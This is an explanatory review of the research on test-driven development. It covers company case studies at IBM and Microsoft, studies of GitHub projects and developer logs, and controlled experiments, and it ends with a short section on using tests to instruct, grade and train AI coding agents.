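# What the evidence on test-driven development says about using tests as the specification for AI-written code

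## What is test-driven development, and how can its effect be measured?

In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes a small automated test that fails, writes code that makes it pass, tidies the code, and repeats this short cycle with the next test. The practice spread from the late 1990s with Extreme Programming, a method that builds software in very short rounds with little design work up front. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how much TDD helps.

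Most tests in TDD are unit tests. A unit test is a few lines of code that call one small part of a program with a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Programmers call this comparison an assertion. People disagree about how small the part should be, but the survey article *Test-Driven Development* (Janzen and Saiedian, 2005) generally takes it to be a single method or procedure. A framework such as JUnit, which Kent Beck and Erich Gamma wrote for Java, automatically runs a collection of tests (a test suite) and lists the failures.

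### The cycle, on a leap-year function

Suppose a programmer wants a function `is_leap(year)`. In the modern calendar a year is a leap year if 4 divides it, except that a century year counts only if 400 divides it. Working test by test, the programmer gets there in four steps. (In the code, `%` gives the remainder of a division.)

1. 2023 is not a leap year. The test expects `is_leap(2023)` to be false, and it fails because the function doesn't exist yet. The quickest code that passes is a function whose whole body is `return False`.
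2. 2024 is a leap year. The new test fails against `return False`. Writing `return year == 2024` would pass both tests, but it merely copies the number from the test into the code. When tidying up, the programmer replaces it with a rule, `return year % 4 == 0`.
3. 1900 is not a leap year. Since 4 divides 1900, the function returns true and the test fails. The programmer adds a check ahead of the rule: if 100 divides the year, return false.
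4. 2000 is a leap year. The check from the previous step now gives the wrong answer, so the programmer puts another one above it: if 400 divides the year, return true.

The result is this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

TDD users call the phases red, green and refactor. Red and green are the colours of the bar that a tool like JUnit uses to show the result, and refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing its tested behaviour. At every step the programmer also reruns the earlier tests, so a fix for 2000 can't silently break 1900. Running a test before the code exists checks the test itself. Turhan, Layman and colleagues (2010) note in *How Effective is Test Driven Development* that if a new test passes straight away, it isn't testing what its writer intended.

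The first two tests don't require the divide-by-4 rule written in step 2. The programmer knew the calendar and supplied it. Beck (2002), in *Test-Driven Development*, the book that gave the practice its usual form, describes a stricter method called triangulation, in which the programmer generalises only when a second example requires it. In Beck's example, a function that compares sums of money at first always returns "equal", and the programmer writes a real comparison only after adding a test that $5 and $6 differ. Beck finds this method odd and uses it only when he is unsure how to proceed; otherwise he writes the general solution directly. Either way, the programmer has to work out the general rule, and wrong programs can pass all four leap-year tests.

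The programmer also chooses the tests. In Beck's *Canon TDD*, a restatement of the method from December 2023, the programmer first lists the cases that the new behaviour has to handle, then turns them into tests one at a time. A programmer who forgets about century years will write neither the test for 1900 nor the code for it, and all the tests will still pass. Beck also warns against making tests pass by deleting assertions or by pasting the program's actual output into the test as the expected value. Pasting the output removes the double check that, in Beck's view, provides much of the value of TDD.

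### Where it came from and what Beck promised

Beck says he rediscovered TDD. As a child he had read a programming book that advised typing in the expected output and then coding until the real output matched it. By his own account, he wrote a testing framework for the Smalltalk language in 1994 and demonstrated TDD to fellow programmer Ward Cunningham in October 1995. The early version was called test-first design, though it was more fine-grained than that name suggests. In *The Cycles of TDD*, Robert Martin (2014) recalls learning it from Beck in 1999 and watching him write about one line of a failing test, then the matching line of code, then the next line of test.

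Beck wrote that TDD might dramatically reduce the number of defects for a given amount of code, if people could really program this way. He said it should also make progress steady and improve design, because code that is easy to test has to consist of small parts that don't depend much on one another. He compared the tests to the teeth of a ratchet on a well crank, because each passing test secures the progress made so far. The harder the problem, the closer together the tests should be. He made exceptions for security and concurrency (several processes running at once), where passing tests can't show that the software meets its goals. He also conceded that his evidence was anecdotal and that no study had yet shown TDD to be better than the alternatives.

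Any of these benefits could come from several parts of the practice. Karac and Turhan (2018), in *What Do We (Really) Know about Test-Driven Development?*, complain that most people equate TDD with writing the test first. TDD also requires programmers to work on small tasks, keep their cycles short and regular, write no more code than a failing test requires, and refactor. The usual advice is a cycle of about five minutes and at most ten. If TDD programmers do better than others, the order of test and code may not be the reason, and much of the research tries to separate the effects of these parts.

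### What researchers measure

External quality is how correctly a program behaves. Company studies mostly measure it by defects, and since projects differ in size, they report defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines of code. A 5,000-line program with ten defects has a density of 2. Heath points out two problems with this measure in the blog post *Measuring TDD Effectiveness*. A programmer who writes the same program in 4,000 lines, with the same ten defects, gets a worse score of 2.5. And the number of defects a team finds before release depends heavily on how hard it looks for them.

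Experimenters usually write a test suite, keep it hidden from the participants, and run it on the finished programs. Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020), in *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*, define external quality as the percentage of these hidden tests that pass. Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, split the task into small features and average the percentage of assertions passed on each feature the participant "tackled", meaning those where at least one assertion passes. In their example, a participant passes 5 of 15 assertions on one feature, 2 of 10 on another and 8 of 10 on a third, which gives (0.33 + 0.20 + 0.80) / 3, or 44%. If the task had three more features with ten assertions each and the participant never got to them, the score would still be 44%, even though the participant had passed only 15 of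 all 65 assertions, or 23%. Fucci and colleagues define productivity as the percentage of all assertions passed divided by the minutes worked.

So two papers can both report "external quality" and mean different things, even when they use the same exercise. Many TDD experiments use a small program that keeps score in bowling. Santos and colleagues checked it with 48 hidden tests, Fucci and colleagues with 58 assertions, and Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano (2005), in *On the Effectiveness of the Test-First Approach to Programming*, with 105 tests containing more than 350 assertions. Readers often can't correct for such differences because, according to *Relevant information in TDD experiment reporting* (2024), experimenters in this field tend not to specify how they measured their results.

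Two common measures of a hidden suite's quality are coverage and mutation score. Coverage is the share of a program's statements, or of its branches (the possible outcomes of each decision), that the tests execute. The body of `is_leap` has five statements. The test for 2023 executes three of them, and adding 1900 and 2000 brings both statement and branch coverage to 100%. The test for 2024 adds no coverage, since it runs the same lines as 2023, but it is the only test that checks an ordinary leap year. Mutation score can reveal that gap when the 2024 test is missing. A tool introduces small faults into the program, one at a time, and the score is the share of them that make at least one test fail. If the tool changes the final 4 to a 5, only the 2024 test fails.

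Santos and colleagues graded their hidden test suites in this way, running them on their own solutions to the exercises. Both suites reached 100% statement coverage, but the bowling suite detected 94% of the planted faults, while the suite for Mars Rover, which involves steering a vehicle around obstacles on a grid, detected 82%. A participant could therefore get full marks on Mars Rover with a faulty program.

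Internal quality is how well the code is structured, which ultimately means how easily someone can change it later. Researchers rarely measure this directly. The studies that Turhan and colleagues reviewed count code features such as lines per method or cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a piece of code (three for `is_leap`, whose two `if` statements each add one). Other counts are meant to measure coupling, which is how much parts of a program depend on one another, and cohesion, which is how closely the contents of one part belong together.

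### Kinds of study

A company case study follows a real team on a real product. In *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM*, Maximilien and Williams studied a group that builds software for shops. They compared its defect rate under TDD with that of a similar earlier system whose programmers had tested in an ad hoc way. People care about this kind of setting, where professionals work for months, but the comparison depends heavily on how similar the two projects were. If the TDD system has fewer defects, the cause could be TDD, a more experienced team, or a stable specification.

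Controlled experiments try to remove those alternatives. In *Improving Development Practices through Experimentation*, Santos, Spisak and colleagues (2018) count a study as a controlled experiment only if it compares at least two ways of working on the same outcome, in a controlled setting, and assigns people to them at random (or at random within groups of similar skill). They exclude studies that let participants work from home, where a colleague might help, and studies that bundle TDD with another technique. This control makes the experiments less realistic. In the 2020 family of experiments, each participant worked alone for two and a half hours on a small exercise. To get firms to take part, the researchers ran the company sessions as training courses, so all the professionals were new to TDD. The professionals also all practised the rival method first and TDD last, so anything they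 learned on the first day could have improved their results with TDD.

Many studies fall between these two. Of the 32 trials that Turhan and colleagues reviewed, 8 were controlled experiments, 10 were commercial projects, and 14 were pilot studies, whose tasks were less structured than those in experiments. The reviewers also graded each trial on whether it had enforced the steps of TDD, but some of the published reports didn't make this clear.

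A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies, which can reveal effects too small for any single study to establish. Rafique and Misic pooled 27 studies in *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*. Pooling doesn't make studies comparable if they measured different things, and it is still subject to publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than unfavourable ones. Santos and colleagues avoided both problems in 2020 by running 12 experiments themselves, with 411 participants and one measure of quality, and pooling the results.

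### The choice of comparison

In these designs, researchers have mostly compared TDD with one of two alternatives. In iterative test-last development (ITL), the programmer works in the same short cycles but writes each test after the code, for example writing the code that handles century years and then the test for 1900. A waterfall control group writes the whole program before testing it.

| | Short cycles | When the programmer writes tests | What could explain a difference from TDD |
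|---|---|---|---|
| TDD | yes | before each piece of code | |
| ITL | yes | after each piece of code | the order of test and code |
| Waterfall control | no | after the whole program | the order, the short cycles, or the amount of testing |

Differences in the amount of testing can distort comparisons between TDD and other methods. Erdogmus and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the control group was supposed to test at the end, but most of its members didn't test at all. They then looked more productive than the TDD group, which had spent time on tests. A quality advantage for TDD in such a study might only show that testing is better than not testing.

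I count this as the single most useful thing to check when reading a TDD result.

 

Of the 36 earlier studies that Santos and colleagues list in the 2020 paper, 29 used a waterfall control and only five used ITL. The waterfall comparison can help a company that now tests at the end find out whether switching to TDD would help, whatever the reason. For that purpose, the 2018 experiment at the Nordic gaming company Paf added a third condition in which developers worked in their usual way. But anyone who wants to know whether writing the test first matters needs the comparison with ITL.

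### Tests in AI work

Tests now have three uses in AI programming. First, they serve as instructions to coding agents, which are AI models that edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat until they judge a task done. A developer can give the agent tests to pass or tell it to practise TDD itself, for example with madappgang's *test-driven-development*, a ready-made instruction file that prescribes the red, green and refactor cycle. Second, SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real code repositories, uses tests to grade agents. The agent receives a description of a problem, such as a bug report, and the code as it stood before human developers fixed it. After the agent changes the code, the benchmark runs tests that the agent could not see. The agent gets credit only if they all pass, both those that failed before the human fix and those that already passed. Third, tests supply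 the reward signal in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The model attempts a programming task many times, and a program runs the tests on each attempt and converts the outcome into a number (in the simplest scheme, 1 if everything passes and 0 if not). Training then makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

Experiments on people who write tests first are most relevant to telling an agent to do the same, although an agent may not share the human weaknesses that TDD helps to correct, such as skipping tests under time pressure. They are less relevant to using tests to judge or reward an agent's work, because a TDD programmer normally writes both the test and the code, knows what the program is for, and has no reason to satisfy the test while missing its purpose. The experimenters used hidden test suites, rather than the participants' own tests, to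 judge whether a program was right, much as SWE-bench does. At least one of those suites missed 18% of the faults that its makers planted.

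## Did companies that adopted test-driven development see fewer defects?

The companies that published figures saw fewer defects, in several cases less than half as many. Most of those figures come from just four teams, one at IBM and three at Microsoft. The IBM team, which is the best documented, changed much more than the timing of its tests.

### IBM's device drivers

In late 2001, a new team of nine engineers in IBM's retail division began using TDD to write a new set of drivers, the programs that let a shop's till work with receipt printers, barcode scanners and cash drawers. Their requirements came from JavaPOS, a detailed industry standard for how such devices should behave, and stayed stable throughout. Once the code passed the engineers' own tests, a separate group tested it against the specification. Maximilien and Williams report that this group found 3.7 defects per thousand lines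 in the 71,400 lines of new code, 47% fewer than the 7.0 per thousand in an older set of drivers whose developers hadn't used TDD.

The older team was more experienced. Its members were on their third release and knew the standard, the devices and their own code thoroughly. Seven of the nine TDD engineers were new to JavaPOS, and none had used TDD before. If only experience mattered, the new drivers should have had more defects.

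The comparison favoured the new team because it set TDD and several other changes against a routine with very little unit testing. Engineers in the division had previously tested their code after writing it, if at all. They usually wrote no unit tests, particularly when the schedule was tight, and they threw away most of the ones they did write. The TDD team wrote about 2,400 automated tests, which a build system ran every day. The team also combined everyone's code daily, whereas earlier projects had waited until shortly before verification, and it adopted a new planning tool.

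The testers also knew about TDD and expected it to work. Before testing began, they forecast 4 defects per thousand lines of code, compared with the division's usual forecast of 8 for new projects. People who expect fewer defects may search less hard for them, though there is no sign that these testers did.

Williams, Maximilien and Vouk (2003) put the drop in defects at about 40%, and IBM's later figures agree. Maximilien and Williams wrote their earlier report while the last round of testing was still under way, so defects found afterwards may explain why their figure was different. In any case, 40% is the safer number to quote.

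Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien (2007), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice*, followed the same product through ten releases, up to the end of 2006. It grew from about 41,000 to 114,000 lines, not counting comments, and the team grew to as many as 17 developers. Defect density fell further in the second and third releases and then stayed well below its level in the first. IBM kept the exact densities secret, so the published chart has no scale on its vertical axis. Sanchez and colleagues note that the product did better than an industry benchmark of 8.2 defects per thousand lines, but the old drivers had also done better than that benchmark. The later releases had no parallel team for comparison, and part of the improvement could have come from engineers getting to know their product.

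The follow-up also makes it harder to credit the team's impressive five-year record of low defect density to writing tests before code. When Sanchez and colleagues asked the developers when they wrote their tests, only three of the 11 who answered said they wrote them before the code. Seven wrote them as they went along, and one waited until about half the code was finished. The team also worked from design documents, which Beck's version of TDD does without.

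Sanchez and colleagues also compared the five drivers with the highest defect density and the five with the lowest. Experienced engineers wrote the best five, while inexperience was common among those who wrote the worst. The best five had more test code on average (0.64 lines per line of program, against 0.44), but the two groups overlapped a lot. One of the best had only 0.13, and one of the worst had 0.76. In this small sample, the engineers' experience seems to matter at least as much as the amount of test code.

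### Three teams at Microsoft

In 2008 Nachiappan Nagappan of Microsoft, working with Thirumalesh Bhat, Maximilien and Williams, studied the IBM case alongside three Microsoft teams, which worked on Windows, the MSN online service and the Visual Studio programming tools. According to InfoQ's *Empirical Studies Show Test Driven Development Improves Quality* (2009), the researchers paired each TDD team with a non-TDD team working on the same product, in the same programming languages and under the same higher-level manager. The TDD teams had 40 to 90% fewer defects per thousand lines of code before release.

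The blog post *Study on benefits of TDD* lists each team's defect density as a fraction of the comparison team's. The times in the table are estimates, and those for Windows and MSN come from Sanchez and colleagues.

| TDD team | Defect density (comparison team = 1) | Reduction | Extra development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM drivers | 0.61 | 39% | 15–20% |
| Microsoft Windows | 0.38 | 62% | 25–35% |
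| Microsoft MSN | 0.24 | 76% | 15% |
| Microsoft Visual Studio | 0.09 | 91% | between 15 and 35% |

So for every 100 defects in the Visual Studio comparison team's code, the TDD team had 9 in the same amount of code.

The pairing rules out some obvious alternative explanations, such as one product being in a harder language than the other, but not differences between the people on the teams. The Windows TDD team had two programmers, so its 62% could easily reflect who they were. That explanation is less likely for the MSN team, which had twelve people, but it is still possible.

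InfoQ also reports that none of the teams knew during development that they would be in a study, which should have kept them from working differently for the researchers. This safeguard was weak at IBM, because Maximilien belonged to the driver team, he and Williams had proposed TDD to the division, and the managers wanted to know from the start how it would affect the defect rate.

Nobody assigned teams to TDD at random, and those that adopted it probably had unusually keen members. Sanchez and colleagues list "a passionate champion" first among the things a team needs. One developer from an MSN project in the research gave a talk at an internal Microsoft conference and wrote about it in a post titled *Test driven development is good*. A developer so committed to better software might have produced fewer defects with another method too.

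The literature is also smaller than it looks, because the five papers describe only four teams. Bhat and Nagappan had already published the Windows and MSN cases in *Evaluating the efficacy of test-driven development* (2006), and the IBM case is the driver project discussed earlier. Williams is an author of four of the five papers. If TDD had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, all four teams would come out ahead one time in sixteen. Companies also have little reason to publicise a disappointing result.

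In a study published in 2011, researchers observed three comparable medium-sized industrial projects as they happened. Two didn't use TDD and the third introduced it. The TDD developers produced higher-quality code that was easier to maintain, but they were less productive. Observing projects directly is better than reconstructing them afterwards, but with only one TDD project, the differences may again reflect the people on it rather than TDD.

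### How much of the drop belongs to TDD?

More testing of any kind is the most serious rival explanation, at least at IBM, where the old routine often produced no unit tests. The IBM testers' comments fit this explanation. Four of the seven who answered a survey said that the drivers reached them in better shape than other products they had tested, and none said worse. One explained that fixing a defect in the drivers generally didn't break anything else, whereas in similar products there was a serious risk that it would. A large suite of automated tests that everyone runs every day would have that effect whether programmers wrote the tests before or after the code.

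More unit tests may not always mean fewer defects. In *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality*, Gren and Antinyan (2019) collected 235 survey responses from seven organisations and found little or no correlation between unit testing and practitioners' opinions of their code's quality. In one of the organisations, they also compared test coverage with defects found after unit testing, and again found a weak correlation or none. This is only weak evidence against the rival explanation, because programmers may write the most tests for the code they trust least, which would hide a real benefit.

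The company studies still have strengths that a short experiment can't match. The teams built real products, and at IBM a failure at the checkout could cost a retailer money. They worked for months or years, long enough for old tests to catch mistakes in new changes, a benefit that hardly matters in a two-and-a-half-hour exercise. The differences are also large, and a slightly better team or a slightly easier product wouldn't plausibly produce a 76% drop.

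A company that does little unit testing therefore has decent reason to expect noticeably fewer defects if it adopts TDD along with the daily builds and enthusiasm present in these cases. A company whose developers already test their code as they write it can't conclude much from IBM's figures, because IBM's old drivers are a poor baseline for that company's work. Short cycles could also explain part of the gain, and it takes an experiment to separate their effect from that of writing tests first.

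### The cost in time

The figure usually given for TDD in industry, 15 to 35% more initial development time, is a subjective estimate by the teams' managers. InfoQ reports that the teams thought lower maintenance costs made up for the extra time. The review *Effects of Test-Driven Development* cites an earlier summary by Jeffries and Melnik in which most other industrial studies also found that TDD took more effort.

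The IBM project shows how rough such estimates are. In 2003 Williams and colleagues wrote that the extra testing had not affected the team's productivity. By 2008 the estimate for the same project was 15 to 20% extra time. The team kept no time records, so Sanchez and colleagues asked the developers how much time writing unit tests added over the whole life of the product, including time spent fixing defects. Of the ten who answered, one said none, three said more than 25%, and the other six gave answers spread in between.

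Nine engineers worked on IBM's first release for about a year, or 108 person-months. If TDD added 15 to 20% to development time, it accounted for 14 to 18 of those months. Based on the defect rates from 2003, the team avoided about 235 defects, each requiring roughly a day and a half of extra work. TDD would then have saved time overall if reporting, tracing, fixing and retesting a defect took longer than that on average. This rough estimate attributes the entire drop in defects to TDD, so the actual work per avoided defect was probably higher. But it also leaves out any defects that customers would have found later, and the value of the tests in the nine releases that followed.

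### TDD among ordinary developers

These teams were all studied because they used TDD. Two groups of researchers instead started with many developers and looked for TDD among them.

In *Analyzing The Effects of Test Driven Development In GitHub*, Borle, Feghhi and colleagues searched 256,572 Java projects from a 2015 copy of GitHub. Only 41,302 contained test files. The researchers counted a project as strict TDD if each test file appeared no later than the program file it matched by name, and if the tests referred to more than 90% of the program's classes. This left 1,991 projects, 0.8% of the total and 4.8% of those with tests. They also tried 39 looser definitions, which let tests arrive up to a week late or refer to fewer of the classes.

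For each definition of TDD, Borle and colleagues kept the larger projects and paired each with another of similar size that had at least one test file. The number of issues (problems and requests that people file against a project) didn't differ between the two groups under any definition. The number of commits (saved changes) that mentioned fixing a bug differed under only one definition, where the matching by size had failed. The pace of commits differed only under some definitions that allowed a week's delay. The researchers conclude that TDD may not be worth its overhead.

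That conclusion is stronger than the data support, mainly because the projects were tiny. Even after the researchers excluded the smaller ones, half of the strict TDD projects had no more than about 82 lines of code and nine commits. IBM's drivers were hundreds of times larger, and TDD has little chance to prevent defects in a program of 82 lines. The researchers' method of identifying TDD projects and bug fixes was also rough. A developer who wrote the code before the test but committed both together would count as test-first, and when the researchers checked 100 of the supposed bug-fixing commits by hand, 21 turned out to be something else. Such errors make the two groups look more alike than they are. The result doesn't seem stable either, since an earlier analysis by Borle, Feghhi and Hindle (2016), *Analysis of Test Driven Development on Sentiment and Coding Activities in GitHub*, found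 fewer bug-fixing commits in TDD projects.

Between 2014 and 2017, Beller, Gousios and colleagues used editor plug-ins to log when 2,443 developers read code, typed it and ran tests (*Developer Testing in the IDE*, 2019). They counted work as TDD if it followed this sequence: a passing test, a change to the test, a failing run, a change to the program, and a passing run. Refactoring that kept the tests passing also counted. Only 43 developers matched this strict pattern, and only one followed it for more than a fifth of the time. A looser definition, which let developers skip the first run and change the program while writing the test, raised the number to 136.

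Participants had said that they used TDD in 574 projects. Beller and colleagues found it in 47 of them, or 8%.

Some of that gap comes from the method. The plug-ins didn't record tests that developers ran outside the editor, and many participants supplied little data. In a smaller sample of 181 developers, corrected for uneven contributions, the shares rose to 6% for strict TDD and 22% for the looser version. But Beller and colleagues had advertised one of the plug-ins to people interested in testing, so TDD is probably even rarer among developers at large. Participants also overestimated how much they tested. They guessed that tests took up 49% of their time, but the logged share was 28%. The slider for this guess started at 50%, which may have raised their guesses, although they had to move it before they could continue.

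These findings don't undermine IBM's defect counts, which came from a defect-tracking system rather than from anyone's memory, but they do cast doubt on whether the teams were practicing TDD. InfoQ reports that the IBM and Microsoft teams followed the usual TDD cycle. Some of them may well have worked that way every day, but only IBM's developers were asked, and just 3 of 11 said they wrote the test first. Opinion surveys are weaker evidence because they include no defect counts. If participants in such a survey resemble Beller's, most of those who report that TDD improved their code rarely or never practice it.

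## What did controlled experiments find about defects and speed?

When experimenters compared TDD with writing tests just after each small piece of code, they found no gain in quality on average and no reliable change in speed. Unlike the company figures, these results can't be skewed by keen teams choosing TDD. But nearly all participants were students or newly trained professionals, and most worked for only a few hours on a small exercise.

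### More tests, but no better programs

In spring 2003, Erdogmus and colleagues ran one of the first experiments in which both groups had to test as they went. They sorted third-year students on a Java course in Turin by skill, then randomly split each skill level between a test-first group and a test-last group. Everyone built a bowling program one feature at a time. The test-first students worked one test at a time, while the test-last students wrote the whole feature and then all its tests. Both groups tested the program only through its text output, so that writing tests couldn't shape its internal design.

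Students could work for as long as they liked, and their total time ranged from a few hours to 25 hours. The researchers therefore measured productivity as features delivered per hour, counting a feature as delivered if at least half of its hidden assertions passed. They measured quality as the share of assertions that passed on the delivered features, with more weight on the harder ones.

Of the 35 students who took part, 24 handed in a usable final version, 11 of them test-first and 13 test-last. The test-first students wrote 52% more tests per hour on average, or 28% more excluding two test-last students who wrote none. Their programs were no better, and the test-last group's average quality was 2% higher. The test-first students also delivered 28% more features per hour, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain a gap that large between such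 small groups.

In both groups, students who wrote more tests per hour also delivered more features per hour, and the test rate accounted for about 60% of the variation in productivity. Erdogmus and colleagues inferred that writing tests first leads programmers to write more tests, and that writing more tests makes them faster. The second inference is doubtful because a fast programmer writes more of everything in an hour, including tests. Both rates are also calculated from the same hours, so a student who takes twice as long over the same work scores half as much on each. To show that writing more tests makes people faster, researchers would have to randomly assign them to write more or fewer tests.

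The researchers suggest that quality didn't improve because the features were small and clearly described, so students could check their work by looking at the output. They also found that, with both methods, students who wrote few tests produced anything from poor to excellent programs, while those who wrote many never produced poor ones.

When other researchers repeated the experiment, the TDD groups didn't write significantly more tests. In *Conformance Factor in Test-driven Development*, Fucci, Turhan and Oivo gave 41 students three hours for a simplified version of the bowling exercise. Seven handed in nothing, or code that didn't compile, which left 18 in the TDD group and 16 in the test-last group. Average quality was 87.4% with TDD and 89.9% without it, and the TDD group's productivity was about a fifth lower. The differences in quality, productivity and number of tests were not significant.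 An earlier replication by Fucci and Turhan, with 58 students working alone or in pairs, also found no significant difference on any of the three measures. Both replications did find the link between test rate and productivity, as would be expected if both measures simply reflected how fast a student works.

Fucci and colleagues also checked whether the TDD group followed TDD. A tool in the editor logged each stretch of work and classified it as TDD or something else. On average, 67% of a student's stretches followed TDD, with a range of 15% to 100%. Students who followed it more closely wrote slightly better programs. The fitted line rises by 9 quality points from never following TDD to always following it, but it explains only 13% of the variation. Better students may also find TDD easier to keep up, which could explain some of the link.

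### What the reviewers concluded

Rafique and Misic, who combined experiments with company studies, reached a more favourable conclusion. Across 27 studies, they found that test-driven development had a small positive effect on quality and little or no effect on productivity. In the industrial studies, both the quality gain and the productivity loss were much larger.

The larger gain in the industrial studies may come from their weaker designs, not from TDD working better for professionals. In *An Industry Experiment on the Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality*, Tosun, Dieste and colleagues counted only three of the eight industrial studies in that review as controlled experiments. The others were closer to case studies or surveys.

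Rafique and Misic also found that productivity fell further in studies where the TDD group put much more effort into testing than the control group did, so at least part of the slowdown is probably just the time it takes to write tests. The gain in quality grew with the size of the task. That could be why exercises lasting a few hours show so little improvement, although the larger tasks may also tend to come from the less controlled studies.

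Munir, Moayyed and Petersen (2014), in *Considering rigor and relevance when evaluating test driven development*, graded 41 studies to try to account for differences between them. They graded each study on rigour, meaning how carefully the researchers had followed and reported their method, and relevance, meaning how realistic the setting was. The nine studies that scored high on both found better external quality with TDD, apparently with some loss of productivity. The studies with high rigour but low relevance mostly used students, and the majority found no difference. Munir and colleagues argue that these less realistic studies bias the overall picture against TDD, and they see "strong indications" that it improves quality.

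Their nine best studies, however, were seven case studies and two surveys. Of the 20 rigorous studies with low relevance, 19 were experiments. So a study could score high on rigour without random assignment, and grading by relevance nearly separated the case studies from the experiments. I think their result shows that the two kinds of study disagree, but it doesn't establish which is right. *Increasing Validity Through Replication* (2020) is more cautious about the same literature and calls for systematic replication to explain the contradictions.

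The reviews mostly agree. Of the six that Karac and Turhan compare, five conclude that TDD improves quality, and the sixth, by Munir and colleagues, concludes that it either improves quality or makes no difference. Four of the six found the evidence on productivity inconclusive. However, the reviews often cover different studies. In *Reliability of Systematic Literatures Reviews on Test-Driven Development*, Uyaguari, Acuña and colleagues examined eight reviews that together cite 105 studies, and only 3% of those studies appear in all eight. Reviews that count every study equally give similar results, but Uyaguari and colleagues found that the results can differ when reviewers separate experiments from case studies.

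That separation matters a great deal in the 36 earlier studies listed in the 2020 paper by Santos and colleagues. The paper gives each result as a percentage gain or loss in quality under TDD, and the medians in this table come from those percentages.

| Kind of study | Studies | Studies with a figure | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case study | 27 | 20 | −39% to +267% | about +30% |
| Controlled experiment | 8 | 8 | −33% to +62% | about +12% |
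| Survey | 1 | 0 | | |

The percentages mix test scores with defect counts, so they give only a rough idea of how large the effects are. The most extreme results are also less impressive than they look. Santos and colleagues attribute the 267% figure to a very small number of participants. The experiment with a 62% gain combined TDD with pair programming, in which two people share one computer. The two worst experimental results, losses of 30% and 33%, came from master's students working on small exercises. Only one of the eight experiments compared TDD with ITL, and its gain was 2.5%.

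### Professionals at F-Secure

Few experiments have involved professionals. Tosun and colleagues found only three earlier ones in industry. In one of them, by George and Williams, pairs using TDD wrote programs that were 18% better than the control group's, but the control group largely skipped testing. Canfora and colleagues had 28 developers at a Spanish company try both methods, and found that TDD led to better unit tests but slower work. Geras and colleagues compared two groups of seven and saw little or no difference in productivity. Neither Canfora's team nor Geras's measured the quality of the finished programs.

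Tosun and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment in 2013 with 24 developers at three sites of the security company F-Secure. All took a three-day course and used ITL first, then TDD twice. The table measures quality only on the features a developer tackled, while productivity is the share of all assertions passed in the time allowed.

| Session | Method | Exercise | Quality | Productivity |
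|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ITL | Mars Rover (new program) | 53.9% | 23.5% |
| 2 | TDD | Bowling (new program) | 76.0% | 47.6% |
| 3 | TDD | MusicPhone (existing program) | 39.1% | 15.9% |

MusicPhone is an application of about 1,000 lines that recommends musicians and plans a trip to their concerts. The developers had to understand it before they could add the missing functions, and they got much less done even though they had three hours instead of two and a quarter.

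TDD looks excellent in the second session and poor in the third, but we can't tell how much of either result is due to TDD, because nobody did the same exercise with both methods. The researchers knew this, but they didn't have half the group do bowling with ITL and Mars Rover with TDD because they feared that the developers would discuss the exercises during breaks, and F-Secure wanted everyone to attend every session. The difference in quality between ITL and TDD on the new programs wasn't statistically significant. The difference in productivity was significant, but when the researchers added the kind of task to their statistical model, only the task had a clear effect.

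This problem carried over into a later paper. *Does the performance of TDD hold across software companies and premises?* (Santos, Järvinen and colleagues, 2018) combined the F-Secure results with those of nine developers at the telecommunications company Bittium, and concluded that TDD scored about 7 points out of 100 below ITL. Averaging the paper's F-Secure scores over the three sites gives 22.5 for ITL and 15.9 for TDD, almost exactly the productivity scores for Mars Rover and MusicPhone in the table. The paper therefore seems to compare ITL on a small new program with TDD on the difficult existing one, and to leave out the session in which TDD did best. At Bittium, every TDD score was close to 2.5 out of 100. Scores that low and uniform suggest that nobody could make progress on the exercise in the time available, so I wouldn't count the 7-point gap as evidence against TDD.

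### Twelve experiments in one family

The 2020 family of experiments by Santos and colleagues is the best attempt so far to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the exercise. It covers 59 professionals at four companies and 352 students at eight universities, none of whom had used TDD or iterative test-last development (ITL) before. In each session, participants did one exercise, usually bowling or Mars Rover, and were scored on the percentage of hidden tests their code passed. Some participants used only one method, while others used ITL for one exercise and TDD for another.

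Scores were low with both methods, mostly averaging between 25 and 50. They were higher with ITL in eight of the 12 experiments and with TDD in four. Pooling all 12, Santos and colleagues found that participants scored about 7 points lower with TDD (95% interval −14.5 to 0.3).

The interval shows how precisely the experiments estimate the average effect. If researchers repeated the experiments many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. This one just includes zero, so the result isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the two methods are equally good. An average loss of 10 points would fit these data well, while an average gain of even 1 point would not. For beginners on short exercises, the experiments come close to ruling out the kind of improvement that companies reported.

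The experiments behind the pooled average also disagree a lot. Some variation is expected even if TDD has the same effect everywhere, because each of the 12 experiments has a limited number of participants. The statistic I² estimates the share of variation beyond what chance would produce. Here it is 68%, so roughly two-thirds of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments. The published figures imply that the true effect typically differs from the average by about 10 points. The effect might then be a loss of 17 points in one setting and a gain of 3 in another.

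### The exercise matters more than the method

Santos and colleagues found one large and consistent influence on the scores, which was the exercise. They estimated these averages with a model that takes both the exercise and the method into account:

| Exercise | ITL | TDD |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 49.2 | 46.5 |
| Mars Rover | 29.4 | 25.0 |

Switching from Mars Rover to bowling raises the score by about 20 points under either method, whereas switching from TDD to ITL raises it by only 3 or 4. One likely reason bowling scores are higher is that its instructions divide the work into small pieces that a programmer can build one after another, and the Mars Rover instructions don't. A 20-point difference between exercises would explain most of TDD's 24-point lead in productivity at F-Secure, where the developers used TDD for bowling and ITL for Mars Rover. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that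 this may have happened.

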